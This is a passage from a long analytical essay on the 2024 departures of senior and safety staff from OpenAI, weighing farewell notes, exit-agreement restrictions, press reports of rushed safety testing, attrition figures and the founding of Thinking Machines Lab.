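Murati resigned on 25 September. Shacknews' *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati is leaving the AI company* printed her note in full. She said she was leaving because she wanted "the time and space to do my own exploration", but did not say what she meant to explore. She wrote that there is never an ideal time to leave a place one cherishes, but this moment felt right. She pointed to two recent releases, a speech feature and o1, a model trained to reason through complex problems. She thanked Altman and Brockman for trusting her to lead the technical organization.

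Murati wrote that OpenAI had brought safety research "from the theoretical realm into practical applications", and had made models "more robust, aligned, and steerable than ever before". She was comparing them with OpenAI's earlier models, so readers could not tell from this whether the newer ones were safe enough.

McGrew and Zoph announced their exits within hours, and Neowin's *OpenAI leadership shakeup* reproduced their messages. McGrew, the chief research officer, had joined in January 2017. He wrote that it was time to take a break and that he could imagine no better capstone to his work than shipping o1. He would stay for two months to help his successor, Mark Chen, who would lead research with chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. McGrew had "great confidence" that they would take OpenAI's research "to AGI and beyond". Of the three September notes, only his mentions AGI. Like Ngo, he was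 confident that the company could build it, which is half of its mission.

Zoph had built the post-training team with Schulman and others, and then ran it. He said he was leaving it in good hands and was very optimistic about the company's future. He said it felt like "a natural point" to look for new opportunities, and that his decision was personal and based on how he wanted "to evolve the next phase of my career". Seven weeks earlier, Schulman had also called his decision personal and based on how he wanted to focus his efforts "in the next phase of my career". Zoph may have borrowed the phrase from Schulman, or both may have used a stock one, but either way it is little evidence of why Zoph left.

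### Altman's account

Altman wrote to staff the same day and then posted the message on X. He said Murati had told him that morning that she was leaving. The three had decided "independently of each other and amicably", he wrote, but given the timing of her decision it made sense to announce everything at once and hand over to the next generation of leaders together. He admitted that the abruptness was not natural. Her reasons, he said, were that there is never a good time, that anything less abrupt would have leaked, and that she wanted to go while OpenAI was "in an upswing". He said Chen's promotion had long been the plan for when McGrew left, though it was "happening sooner than we thought".

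This explains the joint announcement better than it explains the three decisions to leave. Murati led the technical organization, McGrew ran research under her, and Zoph thanked McGrew in his note for being an excellent manager. People who work that closely can reach the same conclusion independently because the same events affect them all. Murati and McGrew both mentioned o1 as a high point, and staff often leave after finishing a big project. But a quarrel over o1 would have led to the same timing, and the press reported one within a week.

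Other journalists asked whether OpenAI's restructuring plans had caused the departures. On the day of the exits, Reuters reported that the company was working on a plan to turn its main business into a for-profit benefit corporation that the nonprofit board would no longer control (The Star, *OpenAI CEO denies exec departures linked to restructuring*, 2024). At a technology conference in Turin the next day, Altman said any link was "totally not true" and that the exits were "just about people being ready for new chapters in their lives" (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). He said he would use the change to "flatten" the company, with several more people reporting directly to him.

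Altman knew what Murati, McGrew and Zoph had told him, but they may not have told him everything, and he was trying to raise billions of dollars that week. None of their notes mentions the restructuring, though some former staff did object to it openly. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher who had resigned in May, wrote on X on 29 September that the nonprofit's control and the cap on investors' profits were part of why she had joined in 2019, and that removing them felt like "a step in the wrong direction". Her post is not evidence that Murati, McGrew or Zoph shared her concerns.

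In the staff message, Altman also gave Joshua Achiam a new job as Head of Mission Alignment. Achiam was to work across the company "to ensure that we get all pieces (and culture) right" so that it could succeed at its mission. This was the closest Altman's response to the exits came to the subject of readiness, and his wording leaves open that some pieces were not yet right. He did not mention the AGI Readiness team, which was disbanded a month later.

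### Weng's confidence in her team

Weng announced her departure on 8 November, about two weeks after Brundage. She had started on robotics in 2018 and spent two years on a robotic hand that could solve a Rubik's Cube. In 2021 she moved to building a team for applied AI research, and in 2023 she took over Safety Systems, which grew to more than 80 scientists, researchers and policy experts under her leadership. She said that after seven years she felt ready to "reset and explore something new". She was proud of everyone on Safety Systems and had "extremely high confidence that the team will continue thriving", as *OpenAI Loses Key Safety Researcher Lilian Weng Amid Leadership Changes* quoted her.

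Of those who left, Weng was the most likely to assess OpenAI's safeguards in her note, because her team built them. She expressed confidence in the people instead, but a thriving team can still face a problem that is too hard for it. Her team, Safety Systems, also worked mainly on released models, so even a direct endorsement of its safeguards would not have shown whether they would work on much stronger systems.

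An OpenAI spokesperson told TechCrunch that the company deeply appreciated Weng's contributions to "breakthrough safety research" and was confident that her team would keep playing a key role in making its systems safe and reliable for hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI said it was working on a transition plan to replace her. According to The Next Web, Johannes Heidecke, who had joined as a safety analyst in 2021, took over the team before the end of 2024.

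### How much a polite note can show

All five writers followed the conventions of the farewell note, which are to thank the boss, praise the team and give a personal reason for going. People write these notes for colleagues they will meet again, and often for future investors. Ilya Sutskever had voted to fire Altman in 2023, but nothing in his note when he left in May 2024 suggested it. He wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial".

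Silence on a subject is therefore weak evidence that the writer has no complaint about it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a departing executive has a serious complaint about safety. If 90% of executives with such a complaint would leave safety out of a farewell note, and all executives without one would also leave it out, a note that doesn't mention safety lowers the chance only to about 47%.

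A denial should count for more, because people are reluctant to publish a specific falsehood that former colleagues can contradict. If one in twenty executives with a complaint would deny it in writing, and one in four of those without it would, a denial lowers the chance that an executive has the complaint from 50% to about 17%. Schulman's statement about support for alignment research is a denial of this kind, but it covers only that subject. He could have thought that OpenAI funded alignment research generously and still have doubted its security, leadership or plans for AGI.

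Silence about AGI readiness means more from the readiness staff than from the executives. Brundage's job was to think about whether OpenAI could handle AGI, so it would have been strange for his farewell to skip the subject, while a research chief's could skip it without surprising anyone. Still, open criticism was clearly possible. Leike had published his in May, and Suchir Balaji, a former researcher, told The New York Times in October that he had left because he thought OpenAI's technology brought society more risks than benefits.

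Two of the five later rejoined OpenAI. Zoph was back by early 2026, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, and Weng returned that July. This makes it somewhat less likely that they left with hidden safety complaints, since people do not usually rejoin a company they think is dangerously careless. But more than a year had passed, and the company or their opinion of it might have changed.

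### What unnamed sources told the press

The press offered less comfortable explanations. The fullest, *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024), described a company whose research and safety teams could not keep pace with its product launches. The article appeared in Fortune six days after the September exits and is based on interviews with current and former employees and others who knew OpenAI's operations, all of whom asked for anonymity.

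Much of the account concerns GPT-4o, which Murati presented in a live broadcast on 13 May. The sources said OpenAI chose that date to steal attention from Google, which was due to show new AI features the next day. One source said the safety teams worked more than 20 hours a day to finish their tests in the nine days they had. The teams pleaded with Murati for more time. She had sometimes delayed launches for them, over the objections of commercial teams, but this time she said the date could not change. OpenAI had not fully completed or verified the tests at launch, though the safety team's preliminary view was that the model was safe to release.

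The same source said that a safety researcher later found GPT-4o might exceed OpenAI's limit for persuasion, meaning the model's ability to change people's views or get them to do things. OpenAI rated its models on several kinds of risk and had promised not to release any that scored "high" or "critical" on one of them. It had rated GPT-4o "medium". If the researcher was right, OpenAI had broken its own rule by releasing the model, and had missed the problem because it rushed the testing.

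OpenAI denied this. A spokesperson said that it had "followed a deliberate and empirical safety process" and that it set release dates based only on its safety and readiness processes. The company attributed the higher scores to a flaw in how the later tests were done. It also argued that hundreds of millions of people had since used the model safely, which gave it confidence in its rating.

The dispute over the score depends on the details of those later tests, which neither the source nor OpenAI supplied. OpenAI's argument from experience is reasonable for common harms, since frequent serious damage would have shown up among so many users. It is much weaker for persuasion, because people who have been persuaded may not know it. It also doesn't address the concern most relevant to AGI, that a company might avoid serious problems after nine days of testing GPT-4o but not after nine days of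 testing a far more capable model.

The claims about o1 are newer and come from fewer people. One source said that Altman pushed to release the model almost as soon as OpenAI had trained it, largely to show investors in the coming funding round that the company still led the field. Many teams under Murati thought o1 was not ready, and some staff found it too inconsistent and not safe enough, but the leadership overruled them. By this account, Zoph's post-training team was still refining the model after its launch on 12 September, which it would normally finish doing before a launch.

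OpenAI answered with a statement from two members of the board's safety committee, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Paul Nakasone, a former director of the US National Security Agency. They said the release "demonstrated rigorous evaluations and safety mitigations" and that the company had delivered o1 safely. As directors they had some independence from Altman, so their statement is more credible than a spokesperson's. But they vouched only for the safety of the release and did not address the claim that Altman had hurried the launch to impress investors.

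Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder who was staying at OpenAI, wrote on X after the September exits that he and Zoph had had "a fierce conflict about compute for what later became o1", but he gave no details. Two teams can fight over computers without disagreeing about safety, so his post confirms that there was tension around the model but not the reason for it.

Press reports do not portray Murati as a safety dissident. Beebom, a technology site, summarized a Wall Street Journal report that she had delayed other products, including a search service and ChatGPT's advanced voice mode, because they were not ready. But if the source is right, she refused to give the safety teams extra time on GPT-4o. The objections to o1 came from teams that reported to her, and the article does not indicate that she shared them. In her farewell, she praised o1 as the start of a new era.

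Kahn and colleagues thought that pressure from both sides seemed to have "taken a toll" on Murati. They added two other possible causes. Brockman would join projects uninvited and push staff to work at his pace, and Murati often had to calm the teams afterwards. Some employees also suspected that Altman considered her disloyal. At a staff meeting on the day he was fired, she said the board had told her 12 hours before announcing the decision, and some of his supporters thought she should have warned him. The New York Times reported in March 2024 that she had taken concerns about his leadership to the board. Through a lawyer, she denied approaching the directors to get him fired, and she later told staff that she had given "feedback" when some directors contacted her. Axios' *CTO Mira Murati leaves OpenAI as other execs depart* (2024) quoted her calling the Times story an attempt by the old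 board "to scapegoat me".

Murati's representative declined to add anything to her note on the day she resigned. When Fortune was preparing its article, a spokesperson denied that burnout, stress over launches or management problems had played any part in her departure, saying that she had a close working relationship with her teams and had chosen to leave after a run of successes. The spokesperson was paid to protect her reputation, but the denial is specific, and Murati knew her own motives better than colleagues who were guessing at them. The reports are therefore better evidence that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o than that the rush made her leave. The Wall Street Journal and Fortune each described the hurried testing from their own sources, but the account of her motives is largely inferred from the pressure she was under.

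The Journal's account of Schulman, as Beebom retold it, also went beyond his note. After Altman's return, he and Brockman tried to bring Sutskever back to work, but Brockman then told Sutskever that the offer had been withdrawn. This reportedly disappointed Schulman, who was also frustrated by internal conflicts and the company's drift from its original mission. None of that contradicts his denial, which was about support for alignment research. If the report is accurate, Schulman's note was truthful about money but left out much of what bothered him, as an honest person might do in a polite farewell.

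Some current employees told Kahn and colleagues that they were content with the way things were going. They expected less conflict now that people they considered too academic, or too worried about safety to release anything, were choosing to leave. Campbell feared the loss of people who had shaped the culture. These employees welcomed it, but they agreed with Campbell that the departures were changing how OpenAI made decisions. Even they would not give their names because, like everyone who spoke for the article, they feared breaking nondisclosure clauses in an employment or exit agreement.

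## What departing staff were free to say

Until May 2024, OpenAI's standard exit papers tied departing employees' money to a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI dropped that condition before any of the nine people who left that autumn announced their departures, so by the company's account it did not bind them. Other limits stayed in force, but they restricted what former employees could reveal about OpenAI far more than the opinions they could express.

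### The exit papers until May 2024

OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, a stake in the company that vests, or becomes the employee's own, over several years. According to Obsolete, vested equity was often most of what a person had earned there. OpenAI asked staff who resigned to sign a general release, giving up legal claims against the company. The release also contained a non-disparagement clause and a clause that kept the agreement itself secret.

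Kelsey Piper, a Vox reporter who saw the agreement, wrote that it barred former employees from criticizing OpenAI "for the rest of their lives" and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who declined to sign it, or broke it after signing, could lose all of their vested equity, which Piper thought was likely worth millions of dollars. She later reported that OpenAI had given some people seven days to sign, although their original contracts allowed 60.

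A hypothetical engineer who resigned in 2023 with $2 million in vested equity could keep it by signing the exit agreement, which barred her from ever publicly criticizing OpenAI. If she refused to sign, she risked losing pay she had already earned. If she signed and then wrote a critical article, even ten years later, she risked losing whatever equity she still held. She also could not disclose that she had made this promise, so people who read her positive farewell message had no way to know that she might have lost the $2 million by writing a negative one.

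The arrangement had been in place since at least 2019. It stayed hidden until Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, refused to sign and gave Piper the details. He estimated that the equity he was giving up made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. He wanted to keep the right to criticize the company, though he wasn't yet sure what he would want to say. One former employee who did sign assumed that the clause could not cover true and reasonable criticism, and later wrote that the fear of losing money had never affected their decisions.

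After Piper's first article, Altman wrote on X that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop" and that he had not known this was happening. Piper then published company documents, and Business Insider reported that one, dated 10 April 2023, carried Altman's signature. It set up the holding company that handles OpenAI's equity and gave the company sweeping power over that equity. The signature does not prove that he knew, because a chief executive can sign a long legal document without reading every clause. But a California employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual", and an unusual clause is harder to overlook.

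In April 2025, Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, submitted a declaration to the court hearing Musk's lawsuit. He called Altman a person of low integrity who had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of OpenAI's practices and how far he was involved in them, Fortune (2025) reported. Markov worked for a rival and was supporting Musk's side of the case, so his word doesn't settle what Altman knew. But his declaration shows that a former employee could by then accuse the chief executive of lying, publicly and under his own name.

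### What OpenAI gave up

On 23 May 2024, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not canceled and would not cancel any vested equity, whether or not they had signed its exit papers. It said it would remove the non-disparagement clause from those papers and release former staff from it, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, apologized for the distress the company had caused. In a statement that Quartz reprinted, OpenAI said it had never taken away vested equity, "even when people didn't sign the departure documents". That may well be true, but people had signed without knowing it.

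Some former staff doubted that the release had legal force. OpenAI told some of them only that it did not "intend to enforce" the agreement, and one pointed out that the original agreement could be changed only in writing signed by both sides. Another noticed that he might be free to criticize OpenAI but still forbidden to mention the agreement that had stopped him, so he asked the company for permission before speaking about it. These doubts concern people who had signed the old papers. On 31 July, five days before Schulman announced his departure, OpenAI told a group of senators that it had updated its documents that month, so someone who resigned that autumn should not have received the old ones.

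Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, wrote to Altman on 1 August that his staff had asked OpenAI for records on 19 July and again on 29 July. Grassley (2024) wanted copies of the revised agreements and the number of times employees had asked permission to give information to federal authorities. A Washington Post story carried by the Press Herald (2024) confirmed that OpenAI had not supplied the documents. When the first of the autumn departures came, outsiders therefore had only the company's description of the revised terms.

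The exception for mutual agreements matters most for the executives. In a mutual agreement, the company also promises not to criticize the departing employee, and a senior person with a lawyer is more likely to get one than a researcher. Piper wrote that Sutskever had such an agreement, so his warm farewell in May is less informative than it looked. Whether Murati, Schulman or Weng had one is not publicly known. OpenAI was inconsistent about the exception. NDTV (2024) reported that Kwon kept it in his letter to the senators, but that same week a spokesperson told the Post that the company had voided the provisions for "all current and former employees".

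### Confidentiality and unsold shares

Kokotajlo refused to sign the exit agreement but did not consider himself completely free to speak, because he had signed a confidentiality agreement when he joined. A confidentiality agreement protects what an employee learns on the job, such as test results, unreleased models and internal plans. It doesn't stop anyone from giving an opinion or using public information to criticize a company.

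Brundage could therefore write that OpenAI was not ready for AGI, and Campbell could write that its approach to safety might not suffice. Confidentiality would have been a serious obstacle if either had wanted to describe a particular test that the company had skipped. The farewells keep closely to general judgments. Confidentiality explains the missing detail well but the friendly tone poorly, since a person can be harsh without revealing a secret.

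In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, signed an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements blocked them from voicing concerns "except to the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". They also argued that ordinary whistleblower laws do not help much, because those laws cover reports of illegal activity and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. Brundage, Ngo, Campbell and Adler are not among the named signatories.

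The signatories asked companies for four commitments:

1. No agreement may forbid criticism about risks, and no company may retaliate by touching a critic's vested equity.
2. Staff and former staff must have a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization.
3. Companies must support open criticism, including in public, as long as trade secrets are protected.
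4. Companies must not retaliate against people who make confidential information about risks public after other channels have failed.

By August OpenAI had announced changes that covered most of the first commitment. It also had an anonymous "Integrity Line", which it said it had opened in March. In a letter to Altman, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan asked how many reports the line had received and how many had reached the board (Warren and Trahan, 2024). The announced changes did not include the fourth commitment, which would have let former employees publish details of a safety failure.

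In Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024), the technology journalist Casey Newton wrote that anyone looking for jaw-dropping allegations in the letter would be disappointed. Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the accompanying New York Times story was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Newton accepted that confidentiality might explain why the charges felt thin. He also complained that such letters contain little about what safe development would look like in practice. Confidentiality does not explain that omission, since people can propose good rules without revealing company secrets. Brundage's farewell is less open to this objection because much of it consists of proposals.

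Kohn (2024), in *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn*, wrote that his law firm had filed a complaint with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment, for one or more current or former OpenAI employees. He wrote that the company's agreements clearly violated the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 law that protects people who report financial wrongdoing. On 1 July the whistleblowers then wrote to the SEC's chair. Warren and Trahan quoted them as alleging that the non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC, and that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. The whistleblowers also objected that staff had to keep the agreements confidential and waive the payments that Congress offers to whistleblowers.

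OpenAI replied to Grassley that its policy protected the right to raise issues with any government agency. The SEC told Business Insider that it does not comment on whether a submission exists (*Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC*, 2024), and it does not appear to have announced any action since. Even if the whistleblowers had fully succeeded, little would have changed about the farewells. Campbell would have had a firmer right to report a securities violation to the SEC, but no new right to describe a weak safety test on her Substack.

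Unsold shares could also discourage departing staff from speaking freely. OpenAI is private, so staff could not sell on a stock exchange and had to wait for occasional sales that the company organized. Piper reported that when employees resisted the threat to cancel their equity, OpenAI had warned instead that it might keep them out of these sales. In its message of 23 May, OpenAI ruled out cancellation but made no promise about access to the sales. Even those who trusted the company to treat everyone equally had a reason for restraint, because their shares would be worth more if OpenAI did well.

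It is hard to tell how much this influenced people. The former employee who had not feared losing money had since gone to METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, and had sold all their OpenAI equity to avoid a conflict of interest. In their experience, confidentiality and the companies' informal power did more than the non-disparagement clause to keep people from criticizing AI companies. A company can be slower to collaborate with a critic or make life harder for the critic's friends on its staff. The former employee also said that many researchers prefer to be neutral experts.

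### Publication review

Brundage openly complained about one restriction, OpenAI's publication review, which controls what staff may publish about their research. He had helped write several versions of the policy and thought it reasonable for a company to set some limits. But he hadn't always agreed with OpenAI's stance, and he said that "for me the constraints have become too much".

Brundage wrote that OpenAI was now so prominent, and people reviewed its output from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on everything he cared about. He did not write that the rules had become stricter. The same policy can become a heavier burden as a company grows. For example, a paper that needed two readers in 2019 might need ten in 2024, any of whom could ask for changes. Two journalists overstated his account. Meyer reported that OpenAI had put increasingly restrictive limits on his research,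 and Obsolete concluded that the company was policing his publications too harshly. Brundage hoped that he and OpenAI would soon be able to publish a paper on his team's scale of AI levels.

Both journalists connected his complaint with an earlier dispute. In 2023 Altman criticized Helen Toner, then a director, for co-writing an academic paper that he considered too critical of OpenAI's commitment to safety, and he reportedly tried to remove her from the board. Toner was not an employee and her paper was not OpenAI research, so her case is weak evidence of how the review worked. It suggests, though, that unflattering research could cause conflict among OpenAI's leaders.

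The economists, who had belonged to AGI Readiness until shortly before it closed, are a better test of what departing staff could say. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, based on a WIRED investigation, reports that one of them, Tom Cunningham, left OpenAI in September 2025 after growing frustrated with the limits on what he could publish. In an internal farewell, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". WIRED's sources said that at least one other member of the team had also left. They believed that OpenAI was holding back findings about the harm AI might do to the economy.

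Cunningham's complaint was more serious than Brundage's, because too many reviewers can delay every paper equally, but a company that favors good news distorts the record even if each paper it publishes is accurate. If five of a team's studies find that AI helps workers and five find that it hurts them, and the company publishes all of the first group and only one of the second, readers will see five hopeful studies and one worrying one.

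The evidence for such a bias at OpenAI is limited. It comes from one man's farewell and from people who would not give their names, and the company did publish some of the team's work. According to Tom Cunningham's staff profile at METR, the organization he joined next, he co-wrote research on how people use ChatGPT. The 2025 dispute also cannot show what happened to Brundage's papers a year earlier, when the team had a different manager. Still, two researchers who had worked on the economic and social effects of AI, and who left eleven months apart, both gave limits on publishing as a reason, so Brundage's complaint looks less like a personal preference.

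### Other reasons to write gently

Departing staff may hold back even when no contract requires it. OpenAI offered Brundage funding, credits for using its models and early access to unreleased ones to support his new work. He wrote that the company had assured him it would not review his publications in return. He had not yet accepted, because the support might compromise his independence or make him look less independent.

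Brundage was right to be wary even of an offer with no formal conditions. Early access helps people who study the most advanced AI, and a company can decline to renew it. A researcher might soften a sentence to keep that access without being asked. By disclosing the offer, Brundage at least let readers take it into account.

He was also still an employee when he published the post, two days before he left. The people he thanked for comments on drafts included Altman, Kwon, company spokesperson Hannah Wong and several outside academics. Writers who show a draft to their chief executive are probably less likely to include insults, even if they are asking for comments rather than permission.

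Friendship also discouraged harsh criticism. Brundage had managed dozens of people, and many of them were staying. Harshly criticizing OpenAI's safety work would have meant criticizing theirs, and might have made their jobs harder.

Brundage may also have written gently so that careful people would keep joining OpenAI, as Obsolete suggested. That would fit his advice that most people who could work there should do so, which would have been strange if he thought the leaders could not be persuaded.

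Staying quiet to help recruitment can hurt the recruits. Someone who takes a safety job because a respected insider left on good terms may overestimate how much influence the job carries. If OpenAI was failing to listen, a frank account would have helped that person decide whether to join and what to demand first. A critic who stays quiet is betting, without the recruits' knowledge, that they will change the company before it wears them out.

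### Restraint or mild disagreement

The departing staff may not have had anything harsher to say, though all of these explanations assume they did. Brundage signed the letter calling for Altman's return in 2023, considered some publishing limits reasonable and praised the company's growing investment in safety. Treating every kind word as a sign of pressure would be unfair, because then no farewell could count in OpenAI's favor.

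Leike's example also weakens the idea that contracts kept people quiet, since he published his complaint six days before the company released anyone from the old agreements. On the day Brundage resigned, Balaji accused OpenAI of breaking copyright law. Neither man's example shows that others felt free to speak, since people differ in how much they have to lose. Kokotajlo's case is also hard to generalize from. He told the Times that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to be first to AGI. He may have spoken more harshly because he was free to, or he may have refused to sign because his views were already harsher than his colleagues'.

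Comparing what the same person said in different circumstances would give better evidence. A writer who was holding back should become more critical after selling their shares, ending any support from OpenAI or testifying under oath, while one who was content should sound much the same. Adler's warning about the AGI race, which Nolan reported ten weeks after Adler had left, is the bluntest of the four farewells, as one would expect if people speak more freely after some time away. But Adler wrote no public farewell in November to compare it with, and the news about DeepSeek may have alarmed him.

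Cunningham's remark about advocacy was in a note to colleagues and became public only through a leak. Brundage published both his note to staff and his public post himself, and the note was only slightly franker about the company's culture. This is modest evidence that his disagreement was mild, at least on the subjects he was willing to discuss with the whole staff.

Readers could also look at what departing staff say about matters that are already public, since confidentiality doesn't prevent them from commenting. Brundage argued against a race with China but did not mention OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047. He may have been tactful, wanted to keep a good relationship with the company, or not felt strongly about the bill.

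Ngo's farewell note referred only to unanswered questions and a loss of trust. He has since written that a significant reason he left was that he found OpenAI's leadership untrustworthy, and that bad safety policies were not a significant reason. The note understated his distrust of the leaders, but readers who took it as a coded warning about safety practices misread it.

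## How many left, and where they went

A count of departures can test the impression that safety staff were leaving OpenAI in unusual numbers, because it doesn't depend on what people were willing to write in their farewells. The main count came from Daniel Kokotajlo, the governance researcher who had refused to sign the exit papers and left in April 2024. He estimated that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety, meaning research on how to keep a future AGI from causing a catastrophe, and that only about 16 of them remained by late August (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*, Fortune).

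### Kokotajlo's estimate

If 14 of 30 people left, the loss was 47%, which fits the "nearly half" in Fortune's headline. Two months later, Obsolete cited the same Fortune article for the claim that more than half had left. That could be true, because Kokotajlo gave round numbers. A drop from 32 people to 15 would be a 53% loss, but a drop from 28 to 17 would be only 39%. However, he didn't claim that a majority had left, and the article doesn't support that claim.

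A majority of the 30 may well have left by the end of the year. If Kokotajlo counted Brundage, Ngo, Campbell and Adler among the 16 remaining, their exits brought the loss to 18 of 30, or 60%. Fortune did not publish his list, so it is unclear whether he counted policy researchers as AGI safety staff.

The number of people who left is more certain than the size of the original group. Goldman named ten of them: Sutskever, Leike, Schulman, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu, Jonathan Uesato, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda and Todor Markov. Kokotajlo would be the eleventh. The figure of 30 for the original group depends on one former employee's view of who was really working on AGI safety. If he excluded ten people whom OpenAI would have counted, 14 of 40 left, or 35%.

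Under a broader definition that included everyone working on the safety of OpenAI's products, the company's safety staff could have been growing while the group Kokotajlo cared about was shrinking. Weng's Safety Systems team grew to more than 80 people in 2023 and 2024, so most of them can't have been among his 30. The two kinds of work overlap, since some of the best methods for controlling current chatbots came from researchers who were worried about AGI. But readiness for AGI depends more on the research that Kokotajlo was counting.

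His wording also leaves it unclear whether the 16 were everyone then working on AGI safety or only those left from the original 30. If he meant only those left, OpenAI could have hired replacements he didn't count. The company knew the answer, but its spokesperson didn't dispute the estimate or offer another one in a reply that Fortune added to the article a day later. The spokesperson said OpenAI was "proud of our track record providing the most capable and safest AI systems" and agreed that rigorous debate about the risks was crucial.

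### A smaller share of a larger company

OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023 and about 1,700 in October 2024. Kokotajlo's 30 people would be about 4% of the first number, and his 16 about 1% of the second. He gave his estimate in August, when the company was probably smaller than in October, so the share then was probably a little above 1%. Any replacements he didn't count would raise it further.

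OpenAI's growth reduced the share of staff working on AGI safety slightly more than the departures did. If all 30 had stayed, they would have made up 1.8% of a company of 1,700. OpenAI would have needed about 66 to keep the original share.

Hiring more salespeople lowers researchers' share of the staff but does not make alignment research any worse. The lower share matters more for the company's culture. Brundage thought staff attitudes were important because regulation left most decisions to the people at the companies. The staff had also shown their power in the letter calling for Altman's return, and a group that makes up 1% of the company has little influence on that sort of action.

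### What rate of leaving is normal

People change jobs often in Silicon Valley, so 14 departures need a comparison. The best-known retention figures for AI laboratories are estimates by SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers from outside the companies, using its own database of 650 million professionals. Fortune (2025) reported that, by this count, Anthropic had kept 80% of its recruits after two years, Google DeepMind 78% and OpenAI 67%. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* added that the figures cover people who joined between 2021 and early 2023, and that Meta kept 64%.

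OpenAI's two-year retention rate of 67% implies that about 18% of staff leave each year, if they leave at a steady pace. At that pace, a group of 30 would lose about four people between January and late August. At Google DeepMind's pace, it would lose two or three. Kokotajlo's group lost about 14, at least three times as many as expected at either pace. Even if he overestimated the departures by a third, the total would be more than double the number expected at OpenAI's pace.

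The comparison is rough. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) cautioned that the AI start-ups' small staffs and short histories make their retention hard to assess. Rankings also change with the measure. Meta had the lowest retention of the four companies but ranked best in SignalFire's later comparison of engineers joining and leaving, with two arrivals for every exit. Still, no plausible correction would turn four departures into 14. Something specific to this group was driving people out, and the obvious candidate is the end of the Superalignment team in May. Some of its members moved to teams where they could continue similar work, but people often leave when a company closes their team, whether or not they think the company is dangerous.

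Obsolete counted a different group, Brundage's early co-authors. Of the 29 authors who were at OpenAI when it published four papers he co-wrote in 2019 and 2020, five were still there in October 2024. Obsolete warned that the 29 may include some overlap, and Brundage may well have been counted more than once because he is an author of all four papers. At the SignalFire rate, about eleven of 29 people would remain after five years, so this group also left faster than usual, though by a smaller margin than Kokotajlo's group.

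Part of the excess comes from one event, the founding of Anthropic. One of the four papers, on the policy implications of the language model GPT-2, had seven authors, and three of them, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, left to start that company. They had reportedly tried to push Altman out over safety, an account that Anthropic disputes. Sutskever and Wu had also left by 2024, and Brundage was leaving, so only Alec Radford remained. Colleagues often leave in small groups, so a single quarrel can have a large effect on a count like this.

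The loss of founders drew more attention from the press but was less unusual. After Schulman left, three of the eleven founders (Altman, Brockman and Zaremba) remained, almost nine years after the company began. Murati, McGrew and Zoph were not founders, so their exits didn't change the number. At the SignalFire rate, about two founders would be expected to remain, so by this measure OpenAI's founders stayed slightly longer than its ordinary recruits would have.

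### Thinking Machines Lab

Murati, Schulman, Zoph and Weng all went to the same new company, Thinking Machines Lab. Axios' *Mira Murati debuts Thinking Machines Lab, her AI startup* (2025) reported that Murati launched it in February 2025 with about 30 employees, and that Zoph was chief technology officer and Schulman was chief scientist. Built In's *Meet Thinking Machines Lab* lists Weng, Andrew Tulloch and Luke Metz as the other co-founders. In July 2025, the company raised about $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion.

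Schulman had left Anthropic after about half a year. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati’s startup*, reported that it was unclear why he had moved again so soon. Anthropic could still offer the alignment work he had gone there for. He rejoined Zoph at Murati's startup, so wanting to work with former colleagues again is a plausible explanation.

At its launch, Thinking Machines Lab set itself apart from its rivals mainly by the product it wanted to build. It planned systems that "work with people collaboratively" and adapt to many kinds of expertise, rather than concentrating only on fully autonomous AI. The company's *Inkling* (2026) introduced its first model in July 2026 and described the mission as building AI that "extends human will and judgment". The company published the model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so that anybody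 could download and modify it. A developer cannot recall a model released this way. Murati may have good reasons to prefer openness, such as preventing a few companies from controlling AI, but someone whose main worry was that OpenAI released models too hastily would be unlikely to publish weights.

The new company soon had trouble keeping its own people. Tulloch left for Meta in late 2025. In January 2026, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, announced that Zoph, Metz and another researcher, Sam Schoenholz, were coming back to OpenAI. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) describes two conflicting accounts of Zoph's exit. Murati reportedly told her staff that the company had dismissed him for "unethical conduct". Simo told hers that Zoph had informed Murati he was thinking of leaving, that Murati had fired him two days later,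 and that OpenAI did not share the concerns about his conduct. None of them commented on the record for the article, and both accounts come from people with an interest in the outcome.

By May 2026, about fifteen months after its launch, the company had lost 13 of its 42 founding members, or 31%, according to The Next Web's *She left the AI race over her health*. OpenAI lost 33% over two years. Weng left in July, the fourth of the six co-founders to go, leaving only Murati and Schulman.

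| | After leaving OpenAI in 2024 | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
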